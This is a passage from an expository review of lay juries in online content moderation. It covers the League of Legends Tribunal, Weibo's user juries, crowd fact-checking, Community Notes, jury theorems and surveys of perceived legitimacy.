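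Participants rated the juries above the status quo on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not on efficacy. The deliberating jury scored higher than the blind vote on care. Of the three conditions, 55 percent of participants ranked the status quo last, compared with the third expected from random ranking. Participants who favored the status quo mentioned speed and placed more trust in the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms.

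These ratings came from people who had just served as jurors, and none of them had a post under review. They might feel differently if six strangers were judging their own comment. The status quo condition also gave participants nothing to do, so the experiment can't separate approval of juries from enjoyment of taking part. In a later comparison, Pan and colleagues found that users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries.

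Participants disagreed about whether a platform should have to enforce a jury's verdict or be free to treat it as a recommendation. The case for a recommendation is strongest when the law leaves the platform no choice or the jury has plainly misunderstood the facts. But if the company can overrule any verdict without explanation, jurors give up their time only to make suggestions. A platform could follow verdicts by default and publish its reasons whenever it overrules one, so that users could at least see how often that happens.

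In *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, Micek and Solovey (2024) studied juries that deliberate. The jurors discussed posts from political subreddits by online chat and aimed for unanimity, partly because earlier research had found that jurors are more satisfied with unanimous rulings. Liberals and conservatives judged separate sets of posts. Other participants then spent two weeks reading feeds that followed either the juries' decisions or those of Reddit's volunteer moderators.

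The choice of system had no significant effect on readers' political positions or their feelings toward the other party, and readers had similar impressions of the two feeds. Jurors on both sides considered the process fair. The study was small and short, so it can't rule out modest effects. Because all members of each jury came from one political camp, the results don't show how a mixed jury would work together.

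### The League of Legends Tribunal

Riot Games opened its Tribunal for League of Legends, an online team game, in May 2011. A Riot employee told Kotaku that players were filing tens of thousands of complaints a day and that the company was too small to handle them by hand. In *Governance in League of Legends*, Kou and Nardi (2014) call this a "hybrid system" because Riot used a crowd of players to help deal with disruptive behavior.

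Only high-level players could serve on the League of Legends Tribunal, according to PC Gamer's *Riot Games hopes tribunal system will clean up League of Legends community*. Ten Ton Hammer's *How the Tribunal System Works* explains that once a player had collected enough reports, the software built a case file with chat transcripts from some of the games in question. Jurors judged this file rather than each complaint separately, which is sensible because several transcripts can help them distinguish habitual misbehavior from one bad evening.

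Jurors in the *League of Legends* Tribunal were anonymous, and those who voted with the majority earned Influence points, an in-game currency. Riot's support staff would check that the judgments were fair, according to the launch announcement in MMOHuts' *League of Legends introduces the Tribunal* (2011).

A reward for voting with the majority encourages jurors to guess what others will think, because a juror who is right when most others are wrong earns nothing. It can also encourage them to vote without reading the file. If the majority votes to punish in 80 percent of cases, a juror who always votes to punish earns points 80 percent of the time without reading anything. A careful juror who matches the majority 90 percent of the time earns only an eighth more per case, and each case takes far longer.

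In a statement quoted by Gameranx, Riot acknowledged that the Tribunal had mistakenly given some neutral or well-behaved players warnings or temporary bans. It added that, since forming its player behavior team, it had not seen a well-behaved player punished often enough to be banned permanently. The need for repeated cases thus protected these players from permanent bans, but not from every wrongful penalty. Riot argued that the real question was what error rate was acceptable. That is reasonable, but Riot itself decided which punishments counted as errors.

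The Tribunal disappeared in early 2014. Kotaku (2015) reported a year later that Riot had said it was "upgrading" the system, but players had heard little more about it. By then, software was handling much of the moderation. Nine months after the Tribunal went down, PCGamesN's *League of Legends player behaviour at record bests despite missing Tribunal* reported that Riot's machine learning system had become "extremely aggressive" toward racism, sexism, homophobia and death threats. Riot said such abuse appeared in about 2 percent of matches.

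A Riot representative later described the Tribunal as slow, inefficient and sometimes "wildly inaccurate," according to *League of Legends Tribunal Probably Isn't Coming Back Soon*. The representative also said it had helped create Riot's system for detecting abusive chat, which took over from the Tribunal.

The representative also conceded that Riot had not found a good substitute for the Tribunal's attention to trolling and "inting," or losing on purpose. One example was a teammate who stopped joining fights and told the enemy where everyone was. Software looking for abusive words might miss sabotage that an experienced player would recognize. In 2022, Riot was testing a new way to ban players in top-level North American games, and RiftFeed's *Remember Tribunal?* (2022) speculated that players might become judges again.

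### Weibo's quarter of a million verdicts

Weibo modeled its juries on common-law courts. It published the cases, so the record is much better than the Tribunal's. Zhao and Hu collected eleven million reported cases from 2012 to 2021. When a user reported a post, the company could decide the case itself, send it to a jury, dismiss it or ignore it. If it chose a jury, the software picked several committee members at random. The user who reported the post and the user who wrote it could each make a statement, and jurors had 24 hours to vote independently and give a reason. Ordinary users heard most cases, while verified experts heard appeals and cases about misinformation. Weibo promised to act on the verdicts, usually by deducting points from a user's "credit" score.

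Juries decided about 259,000 cases, roughly 12 percent of those reported while the system was active. Jurors cast 84.5 percent of their votes for the person who filed the report, and that side won about 96 percent of the cases. Only 5.8 percent of cases were close, meaning the gap between the two sides was no more than a fifth of the votes. Harassment cases were close more often (9.6 percent) than verbal abuse cases (3.9 percent).

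This use of a jury is puzzling because the company could have settled most of these cases itself. Zhao and Hu suggest that Weibo wanted public backing for decisions that might cause resentment. Excluding cases it ignored, the company sent juries 2.3 percent of cases with one complainant and 37.8 percent of those with more than three. These figures are consistent with that explanation, but Weibo may instead have thought that a dispute involving more people deserved a wider hearing.

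Weibo also controlled which subjects reached the jurors. Jurors decided more than 250,000 cases of harassment and verbal abuse but only 315 of misinformation, a sensitive category in China because it can involve claims about public affairs. The company dismissed about five in six of the misinformation cases it reviewed itself. Posts that the state forbids generally disappeared before anyone could report them.

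A reported user's chances of winning were better before a jury than before the company, though they were poor in both.

| Type of case | Reported user won when Weibo decided | Reported user won when a jury decided |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | 0.23 percent | 2.70 percent |
| Harassment | 2.84 percent | 7.40 percent |
| Plagiarism | 4.01 percent | 7.26 percent |
| Misinformation | 0.10 percent | 9.84 percent |

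Weibo may have sent juries the cases where the reported user had a better defense, so the table doesn't prove that jurors were more lenient. In a statistical model that included the type of case and whether software had found the post harmful, juries were more likely than the company to side with the complainant in several categories.

The votes are somewhat reassuring about permanent minorities. Of the jurors who had voted at least five times, 71 percent had at some point opposed a majority of 80 percent or more, so dissent was spread widely, unlike in the example of two raters who are outvoted on every disputed comment. However, the records don't include jurors' religion or ethnicity, so they can't show whether members of one group kept losing on the subjects that mattered most to them.

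### Fading effort and brief effects

More than 76,000 people served on Weibo's juries by the end of 2021. Half of them cast no more than nine votes, while the most active cast about 1,300. To measure how much effort they made, Zhao and Hu looked at how unusual their written reasons were. If a share *q* of all notes are identical, each of those notes carries

−log₂ *q*

bits of information. The most common note, "Decide.", appeared more than 1.2 million times and carried only 2.12 bits, which means that it made up almost a quarter of all notes. A note that appeared only once carried 22.14 bits.

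The average length of jurors' written reasons fell over time, both for experienced jurors and for each month's newcomers. In 2013, more and more jurors entered a blank space or a punctuation mark instead of a reason. Meanwhile, complainants won a growing share of cases. A short note doesn't prove that a juror ignored the evidence, since experienced jurors may have worked just as carefully but grown tired of typing. But such notes explain little to people accused of breaking a rule, and Zhao and Hu see the decline as a sign that volunteers had no lasting incentive to make an effort.

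The verdicts seemed to affect behavior, at least for a while. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions* uses the fact that jurors were assigned at random and some were stricter than others. Two people who had written similar posts could face different numbers of hostile votes by luck, so a later difference in their behavior is probably an effect of the votes. On average, harsher judgment led to a large but brief fall in the reported users' use of offensive terms. The researchers found no such effect among women, who faced largely male juries. They relate this to earlier evidence that people respond less to criticism from outside their own group, which is a reason to consider who sits on a jury even when the verdict would be the same.

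Weibo quietly suspended the system in 2014 without a clear explanation. Zhao and Hu suspect that tighter internet regulation was one reason, since China's internet regulator was gaining power at the time. When Weibo revived user juries in 2021, its rules required the committee to accept the company's "unified management and instructions." Hundreds of people now vote on each case, and complainants still usually win by a wide margin. *Boundaries of Speech in the Community's Eye*, a study of 8,654 posts brought before the new committee, calls the arrangement "surrogate censorship."

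### What jurors get out of it

*Digital Jurors* (Yu, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who served on juries at Weibo and at Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Both platforms use blind votes. Jurors spoke of civic duty, but some of what they described was closer to entertainment or a small online chore. Yu connects the chores with "hope labor," unpaid or poorly paid work that people do because they hope it will lead to something better. These motives can coexist, and a juror who finds the cases entertaining may still judge them well, but may not take care over a dull one.

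Yu concludes that leaving out deliberation limits how democratic these juries are, even if they resemble courts. This fits Fan and Zhang's finding that people saw more care in a jury that discussed its cases. It also fits the decline in effort on Weibo, where jurors wrote reasons but did not discuss them with each other.

Two other Chinese schemes use juries for video comments and shopping disputes. The video site Bilibili introduced a Disciplinary Committee of users in 2017 to judge reported *danmu*, comments that scroll across a video. These are full of slang and wordplay that automated filters interpret poorly, so the company needs the knowledge of regular viewers. At Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, buyers and sellers volunteer as jurors in disputes over transactions. Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms* focuses on in-group bias, since jurors may sympathize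 with whichever group they belong to, buyers or sellers. A moderation jury could have the same problem if most of its members often report others, or if most often have their own posts reported.

Platforms may also have a commercial reason to offer jury service. *The empowerment effect of jury-based content moderation* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats jury service as a form of empowerment and concerns "user stickiness," or how strongly a platform holds on to its users. A company might keep running juries to retain users even if they saved no money on moderation. But if retention were the goal, the company would have an incentive to pick cases that jurors enjoy, and retention figures don't measure whether accused users got a fair hearing.

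### Ten thousand hours a day

Suppose a platform has 10,000 disputed posts a day and gives each one to twelve jurors for five minutes. Each case takes an hour of people's time, so the total is

10,000 × 12 × 5 minutes = 600,000 minutes,

or 10,000 juror-hours a day. That is the work of 1,250 people with eight-hour days. If the platform paid them $15 an hour, it would spend $150,000 a day. If it relied on volunteers, it would need 120,000 votes a day. Zhao and Hu's figures imply that Weibo's jurors cast roughly five million votes in all, which this platform would use up in about six weeks.

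Five minutes is also short, because the four-minute minimum for discussion in Fan and Zhang's experiment would leave only one minute to read the thread. Smaller juries and blind votes would save time, but they would reduce the variety and conversation that make a jury worth having.

A platform could start with three jurors and add nine more only when the first three disagree. If they disagree on 30 percent of cases, the first round takes 2,500 hours and the second takes 2,250, so the total falls by more than half, to 4,750 hours. But three people can agree by chance. When users are evenly divided about a post, the first three jurors will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the platform will wrongly treat the case as easy.

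Choosing cases more carefully would save more juror time. If 5.8 percent of the 10,000 disputes were close, as on Weibo, and the platform could identify them, it would need only about 580 juror-hours a day, or 73 full-time jurors. It can't identify them perfectly in advance, but some kinds of case are clearly poor candidates for a jury. Spam accounted for 57 percent of all reports on Weibo, and a filter can handle it nearly as well as a jury. Threats of violence can't wait 24 hours for a vote. Doxing, the publication of someone's private information, does more harm each time another juror reads the post. Weibo's juries decided only three doxing cases in the whole period.

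A jury is a better use of time when the verdict depends on what words or actions mean within a group, as with sabotage in a game or "you people" in a thread about a mosque. It also makes sense to give more time to cases with serious consequences. An hour of jurors' time seems excessive for one rude comment, but modest for a permanent ban that would take away contacts and work someone had built up over years. Appeals against such bans would be a natural place to start, because the banned user has already shown that they care about the outcome.

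Weibo sent appeals to its expert committee, which reversed only 1.4 percent of 25,489 decisions. Most of those cases concerned spam, so the low figure may mean the original decisions were usually right. An appeal jury would be more useful for disputes over meaning, where a second panel might notice something the first reviewer missed. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) disguised jurors from one another between cases to test a separate question, whether one jury would reach the same verdict as another.

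It also makes sense for jurors to spend longer on a case if its verdict will settle others. Suppose 500 posts a day repeat the same disputed phrase. Separate juries would spend 500 juror-hours on them and might disagree. One jury of twelve could discuss the phrase for two hours, using 24 juror-hours, and give moderators an example to follow. But the jurors would then be making a rule for users who had no part in the case, and moderators would still have to decide which later posts were similar enough for the example to apply.

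## Are the verdicts of lay juries consistent and accurate?

Moderators can treat a jury's ruling on a disputed phrase as an example to follow only if the jury would have ruled the same way on another day. A test of consistency therefore checks whether the same jury decides similar cases the same way. Other tests compare a jury's verdicts with those of experts, or with what the community wants. A jury that removed every post, for example, would pass the consistency test but could fail the others.

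Agreement with experts is a good test of a jury's accuracy on factual claims. A photo shows last week's flood or one from ten years ago regardless of who is judging, and professional fact-checkers know better than most people how to find out which. Agreement with experts is a poor test for toxicity, where the expert is usually a reviewer trained in the company's rules.

Agreement with the community is a bad test of verdicts about facts, because a popular claim can be false. It is a more reasonable test of verdicts about rudeness, as long as someone specifies who belongs to the community. Both kinds of verdict need to be consistent, since nobody can follow a rule whose meaning changes every week, but consistency isn't enough on its own.

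### The same jury twice

Researchers can test a jury's consistency by giving it two similar cases, as long as the jurors don't recognize each other. If they do, they will remember their first verdict and may repeat it to seem fair. Hu and colleagues avoided this by changing the pseudonyms that participants saw, so that a group could meet again without realizing it. The experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 online trials, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed the case by text first.

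Groups that discussed their cases gave consistent verdicts about 63 percent of the time. The researchers formed "nominal groups" by combining the answers of people who had never talked to one another, and these were consistent only about 46 percent of the time. If each case had two possible verdicts, pooling votes did no better than chance, which would produce matching verdicts half the time. The groups that talked were still inconsistent in more than a third of trials, although some of those differences may have been justified because the cases were similar but not identical.

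Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever opinion most jurors held at the start. Based on earlier research, they had expected chance remarks early in a discussion to lead the same people to different verdicts.

Hardening could make a jury more consistent. Suppose five jurors vote three to two to remove a comment, and each has an 80 percent chance of voting the same way on a similar case. The jury will repeat its verdict only 65 percent of the time, because one change of mind can reverse such a narrow majority. If all five favor removal, the jury will repeat its verdict 94 percent of the time. A discussion that permanently wins over the two dissenters therefore makes the jury much more predictable, whether or not they were right; in the "you people" case, they might have been the only jurors who understood the comment.

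The experiment tested whether the same jury reaches consistent verdicts. A platform that draws a new jury for each case also needs different juries to agree, and hardening could make that less likely. If two juries start with narrow majorities on opposite sides, discussion may turn a small difference between them into a large one.

### When more jurors help

The usual mathematical argument for juries is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of *n* jurors independently has a probability *p* of finding it. For an odd number of jurors, the probability that the majority is right is

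Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *n*. With three jurors who are each right 60 percent of the time, either all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 0.648.

| Jurors | Majority is right if each juror is right 60 percent of the time | Majority is right if each juror is right 40 percent of the time |
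|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 3 | 65 percent | 35 percent |
| 11 | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 101 | 98 percent | 2 percent |

The last column shows a risk for moderation. If most jurors don't recognize "you people" as a jab at Muslims, adding jurors makes a mistake more likely.

The theorem also requires jurors' errors to be independent, and errors can be correlated even when jurors never speak. In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, the philosopher Hedden discusses a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about jurors who all see the same evidence. As such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches but can't exceed the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If jurors see a comment without its thread, a thousand of them will mostly make the same mistake as eleven would.

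A shared interest can also bias jurors. Kwan and colleagues found that Taobao jurors who were sellers themselves were about 10 percent more likely to side with sellers. They concluded that larger panels may not be an efficient remedy. Experience was more effective, reducing the bias by 95 percent.

The theorem fits toxicity cases least well because they may have no right answer. Its arithmetic still applies, but it shows only how reliably a jury reflects majority opinion. If 60 percent of a forum's members would remove a comment, a random jury of eleven will side with them 75 percent of the time, and a jury of 101 will do so 98 percent of the time. The larger jury's reliability is no evidence that the majority is right, and it means that the other 40 percent get their way less often.

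### Should jurors talk first?

Hedden argues that court juries should not discuss a case before voting, at least not in the free, unstructured way they do now. When jurors influence each other, their votes are no longer independent, so Condorcet's jury theorem no longer supports trusting the majority. Hedden admits that this argument isn't enough by itself, because discussion might improve jurors' judgment enough to outweigh the loss of independence. The case against discussion therefore depends largely on evidence about how groups behave.

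One danger is a cascade, in which people sensibly follow those who spoke before them and all end up wrong. Hedden describes an experiment in which an urn held either two red balls and one white or two white and one red. Each person in turn looked at one ball in private, put it back and announced a guess about the urn. If the first two people guess "mostly red," the third should guess the same even after seeing a white ball, because the two earlier guesses outweigh it. Everyone after the third person is in the same position, so their guesses add no information.

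Cascades can make public guessing less accurate than a secret vote. Each person sees one ball, which indicates the correct urn two-thirds of the time. If people trust their own ball when the evidence is otherwise even, a long sequence of public guesses will settle on the wrong urn about 20 percent of the time. A secret vote by eleven people who had each seen one ball would be wrong 12 percent of the time.

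Jurors also give in to social pressure. Hedden cites a study of about 3,500 jurors in four American courts, which found that 38 percent of juries included someone who voted for the verdict but privately disagreed with it. Some of these jurors may have voted that way because they wanted to go home. Other studies found that men and people of higher social status speak more on juries. This is a particular problem for a moderation jury that includes members of a minority so that other jurors can learn from them.

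Hedden also expects discussion to make verdicts less predictable. In one study of mock civil trials, the damages juries awarded after discussion varied more than the averages of what their members had wanted beforehand. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, however, the verdicts of groups that talked were more consistent than pooled votes. The type of decision may explain the difference. Hedden notes that damages have no upper limit, which may have increased the variation, whereas a moderation jury usually chooses between a few actions.

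Hedden accepts that discussion can clear up misunderstandings about language. This benefit matters more in moderation than in many trials, because a disputed comment often consists only of language.

A platform could keep this benefit and reduce the pressure by having jurors vote privately, post anonymous explanations, and then vote privately again. This resembles the Delphi method, which Hedden suggests as an alternative, along with simple voting and averaging jurors' probability estimates. Hu and colleagues' results don't show whether this limited exchange would make verdicts as consistent as a full conversation does.

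### Lay raters and fact-checkers

Factual claims allow a more direct test of accuracy, because researchers can compare lay judgments with those of professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for possible fact-checking. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 lay Americans rated articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half of the lay raters also saw each article's publisher.

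All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or "can't tell") only 49 percent of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When laypeople saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them, balanced by political party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation between fact-checkers.

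This comparison favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than a single one and so easier to correlate with. If pairs of fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with one of them. By that rough calculation, the crowd of 22 agreed with a fact-checker slightly less than another fact-checker would, which is still a good result for people who read only a headline.

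The crowd did worst where professional fact-checkers disagreed. Allen and colleagues measured how often a crowd of 26 would rate a random true article above a random article that wasn't true. Across all articles, the figure was 86 percent for crowds that saw the publisher. It was at least 90 percent when the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 78 percent when they were not. Disagreement among fact-checkers limits the crowd's score, just as disagreement among raters limits a toxicity classifier's score.

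In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison by scoring both crowds and panels of journalists against one journalist who was not on the panel. They divided raters into three groups, with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and 54 people in each group rated each of 368 articles. One group only looked at the article, another also searched for evidence, and a third reviewed links that the second group had found.

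| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lay raters needed to do as well as one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to do as well as two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters needed to do as well as three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

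People who reviewed the same links agreed most, but a large panel of people who had done their own searches came closer to the journalists' judgments. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led raters to make the same mistakes, which didn't cancel out in the average. This fits Condorcet's condition that jurors judge independently, and shows why a platform shouldn't take agreement among jurors as proof of accuracy.

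Searching may help somewhat less than it appears to in the table. The longer task put more people off, so 2,185 people had to start it to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 to get 623 in the group that did no research. Those who stayed may have been more careful. Research also did little to bring liberals and conservatives together on one of the two collections of articles. That collection came from an earlier study that had found crowds did worse than a single journalist.

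Even on questions of fact, agreement with experts is not a neutral test of accuracy. Among people who did their own searches, it took about two liberals, or between five and six conservatives, to do as well as one journalist. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the conservatives were less accurate or the journalists shared some of the liberals' bias.

In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) studied how crowd workers decide whether a post is political, a judgment that falls between fact and opinion. They used tweets from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation campaign and told the workers, falsely, that they were moderating a real website that banned political content. Some workers used their own idea of "political", while others applied Twitter's official policy. The researchers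 combined the answers in teams of three.

Workers' own politics made them worse at recognizing some political posts, and the best methods for combining answers took account of different perspectives. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They left the makeup of each team to chance, so they didn't directly test deliberately mixed teams. The answer key also relied on judgment, since the two experts who wrote it agreed on only 76 percent of posts in their first round.

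### Agreement across political lines

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, is the largest system of lay judgment in use. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. In the design that X has published, the software predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software works out from past ratings without asking users about their politics. If only one side likes a note, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ accounts for its good ratings and *i*ₙ stays low. The software displays a note only when *i*ₙ is high enough, so a large majority from one side isn't enough to get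 a note displayed.

The notes that appear tend to be accurate, but many useful ones never appear. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* reports a study in which notes about COVID-19 vaccines matched expert judgment about 97.5 percent of the time. It adds that users can respond quickly, whereas one of Meta's main fact-checking partners managed only about 125 stories a month. But a note needs support from both sides before it appears, and on divisive subjects it may never get it. Partisans still seem to help with fact-checking. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* finds that politically motivated users flag more posts and distinguish true from false at least as well as others, though with more bias. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which writing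 notes in teams helped less when people knew each other's political affiliation. Politically mixed teams wrote better notes on Republican posts but not on Democratic ones. All of these findings concern factual context, which *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) distinguishes from detecting hate speech or harassment. A comment such as "You people ruin every thread you touch" can be hostile without making a false claim that a note could correct.

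### Matching the rest of the team

When a case is about conduct, researchers can compare one person's decision with what most of a group would have decided. Moderators of the same forum often differ from that majority. Koshy and colleagues cite two studies in which moderators of large Reddit forums reviewed comments independently. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23 percent of the comments in one study and 13 percent in the other. Most of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed nevertheless thought disagreements were rare, perhaps because moderators seldom see each other's decisions.

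The tool Venire uses a model to choose which cases to send to a panel. In a simulation with toxicity ratings, choosing cases in which the first person's decision conflicted with the majority that the model predicted helped decisions match the majority of raters much more than choosing the cases on which the model expected moderators to be most divided, which barely helped.

A panel is only slightly more likely than a single moderator to match the majority when opinion is almost even. If 55 percent of a team would remove a comment, one randomly chosen moderator will match the majority 55 percent of the time and a panel of three will do so 57 percent of the time. But if 80 percent would remove it and the first moderator votes to keep it, adding two more randomly chosen moderators will reverse that decision 64 percent of the time.

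Choosing divisive cases revealed more disagreements than choosing cases at random. This can be useful even if it doesn't make individual verdicts more consistent, because a team that discovers a disagreement can clarify its rule. When six moderators tried Venire, one considered a comment that called another user a Marxist and noted that some people would take the word as an insult and others wouldn't. A vote would settle that one comment, but the team would still need to decide how its rule on rudeness applies to political labels.

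### Matching the rest of the community

A team of moderators can agree with one another and still disagree with many of the people they moderate. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated moderation by repeatedly drawing teams of 20, with different mixes of people, from 16,221 respondents to Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey. For each comment that someone on the team had rated, the simulation randomly picked one such person and used their answer to decide whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed.

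Groups generally did better when more of the moderators were like them. As the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction in toxicity that women perceived fell from 22.5 to 12 percent. A team that matched the US population did not treat everyone equally either. Chen and Lee compared that team with three others based on real groups, such as Reddit's moderators. Under all four, Black respondents got the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6 and 13.5 percent, although they had asked for removal more often than white respondents. LGB respondents got 9.3 to 11.4 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent for everyone else.

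Even when five moderators decided each comment by majority vote, Black respondents remained less protected than white respondents until about 60 percent of the moderators were Black. Chen and Lee had to estimate many of these votes because most people in the survey had never rated the comments. But the result makes sense if groups object to different comments, since the rest of the panel will usually outvote a small group.

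The simulation may overstate in-group protection. Each comment had only about five ratings, so a moderator might be one of very few people representing their own group's opinion of it. If the moderator's own toxicity rating counted toward that opinion, part of the apparent protection would reflect moderators' agreement with their own ratings.

The measure also counts only the toxicity that a team removes, so a team that removed every comment would get a perfect score for every group. To find out whether a jury gives a forum's members what they want, a researcher would need to show a sample of members both the posts the jury removed and the posts it kept, and count how many of the removals and how many of the kept posts each group considers mistakes.

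## Do users accept jury decisions as legitimate?

Even a jury that rarely makes mistakes by its forum's standards will disappoint someone in every disputed case. If it removes "You people ruin every thread you touch," the author may feel censored, and if it leaves the comment up, the person it was aimed at may feel abandoned. A jury has perceived legitimacy if people on the losing side still accept its right to decide. Survey experiments offer only limited evidence that users accept juries more readily than other moderators, even though jurors are fellow users who don't work for the company.

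### Five statements from research on courts

James Gibson and other political scientists developed survey questions to find out why people accept court rulings they dislike. Pan and colleagues adapted these questions to content moderation. After showing Facebook users a decision, they asked how far the users agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that

- they were satisfied with how the process had handled this decision,
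- the process could be trusted,
- it could be fair and impartial,
- Facebook should keep using it, and
- it should be the authority making moderation decisions.

The fourth statement measures what Gibson calls institutional commitment, meaning support for an institution's existence. The fifth measures decisional jurisdiction, meaning support for the institution's power over a particular kind of question. The answers add up to a score between 5 and 25. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92).

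One weakness of the total is that it includes satisfaction with the decision, so it will be higher when people get the outcome they wanted, whatever they think of the institution. Satisfaction is specific support, while the other four statements come closer to diffuse support, the goodwill people keep toward an institution even after a disappointing ruling.

### Experts against juries

Pan and colleagues started with 58 Facebook posts that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. Some came from a database of posts by police officers. In a preliminary survey, 56 people said whether Facebook should remove each post, and the researchers chose nine on which opinions varied widely and were split fairly evenly.

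In the main experiment, 93 American Facebook users each saw four posts. They said whether Facebook should remove each post, then read that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had removed it or left it up. The researchers chose the outcome at random and revealed only at the end that the decisions were invented.

In the short descriptions, the jury and the expert panel each had six members who held a structured discussion by video and reached a unanimous decision. The jurors were randomly selected Facebook users trained in Facebook's rules, while the experts specialized in content moderation, human rights and digital rights. The comparison is therefore mostly about who the members were, rather than how they reached a decision.

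The researchers had predicted that juries would score highest. Instead, experts scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms. Juries did not differ significantly from algorithms or contractors, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equal. The estimated gap between juries and algorithms was 0.13 points, with a margin of error of more than a point.

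Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, states that participants also saw experts as more legitimate than contractors. Experts scored 1.02 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The brief's ranking gets some support from a later question comparing all four processes directly, in which 35 percent of participants chose contractors as the least trustworthy and only 9 percent chose experts.

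In the same comparison, 28 percent of participants trusted juries most and 27 percent trusted them least. Participants worried that jurors would impose their own views (30 percent) and that Facebook would not vet them carefully enough (26 percent). Few gave independence from the company as a reason to prefer juries, although it is one of the main arguments for them. Participants did like the idea of several people deciding together, which 42 percent mentioned in some form. This suggests that they distrusted the choice of jurors more than the idea of a panel.

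### Agreement with the outcome

Whether a decision matched what the participant wanted mattered more than who made it. Participants who strongly agreed with the outcome gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who strongly disagreed, more than four times the gap between experts and juries.

Pan and colleagues also analyzed each statement separately, so readers can see how much of this effect comes from the question about satisfaction.

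| Statement | Experts' lead over juries | Effect of strong agreement with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with this decision | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Can be fair and impartial | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Can be trusted | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| Facebook should keep using it | 0.43 | 1.4 |
| Should be the authority | 0.63 | 1.3 |

Without the satisfaction question, agreeing with the outcome still adds about 4.9 points out of a possible 16, nearly three times the experts' lead of 1.7. So people who disliked a decision also thought less of the institution that made it. The table shows that participants considered juries only a little less fair than experts but were much less willing to make juries the authority.

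Who decides still matters, even though process has a smaller effect on legitimacy than outcome. The 7.4 points measure how much a disputed outcome divides users. When users are evenly divided over a post, reversing the decision pleases one half and disappoints the other, so average legitimacy stays about the same. Choosing a more trusted process can raise scores in both groups without the platform taking a side.

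However, no process in the experiment clearly reduced the effect of disagreement on legitimacy scores. If participants had extra goodwill toward juries, disagreeing with a decision should have lowered juries' scores less than algorithms' scores. Pan and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind, though 93 participants were too few to rule out a modest one.

The random outcomes also meant that juries could not earn legitimacy by reaching verdicts that more users like, as a real jury might. Suppose everyone has strong opinions, and a jury's verdicts please 70 percent of users while an expert panel's please 50 percent. The extra agreement would add 0.2 × 7.4, or about 1.5 points, to the jury's legitimacy, almost enough to cancel the experts' lead.

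Ordinary users and professionals seem to want different outcomes. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) asked 863 registered users of an American publisher's comment section to judge real comments in five categories, including hate speech, threats and personal attacks. The users would have published about two-thirds of the comments. Their choices differed from those of the site's professional moderators, most of all on hate speech. A panel that follows professional standards might gain respect for its expertise but lose some of it by removing comments that most users would keep. Lay judges aren't lenient everywhere, though, since Weibo's juries nearly always sided with the complainant.

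### Supposing that the jury got it wrong

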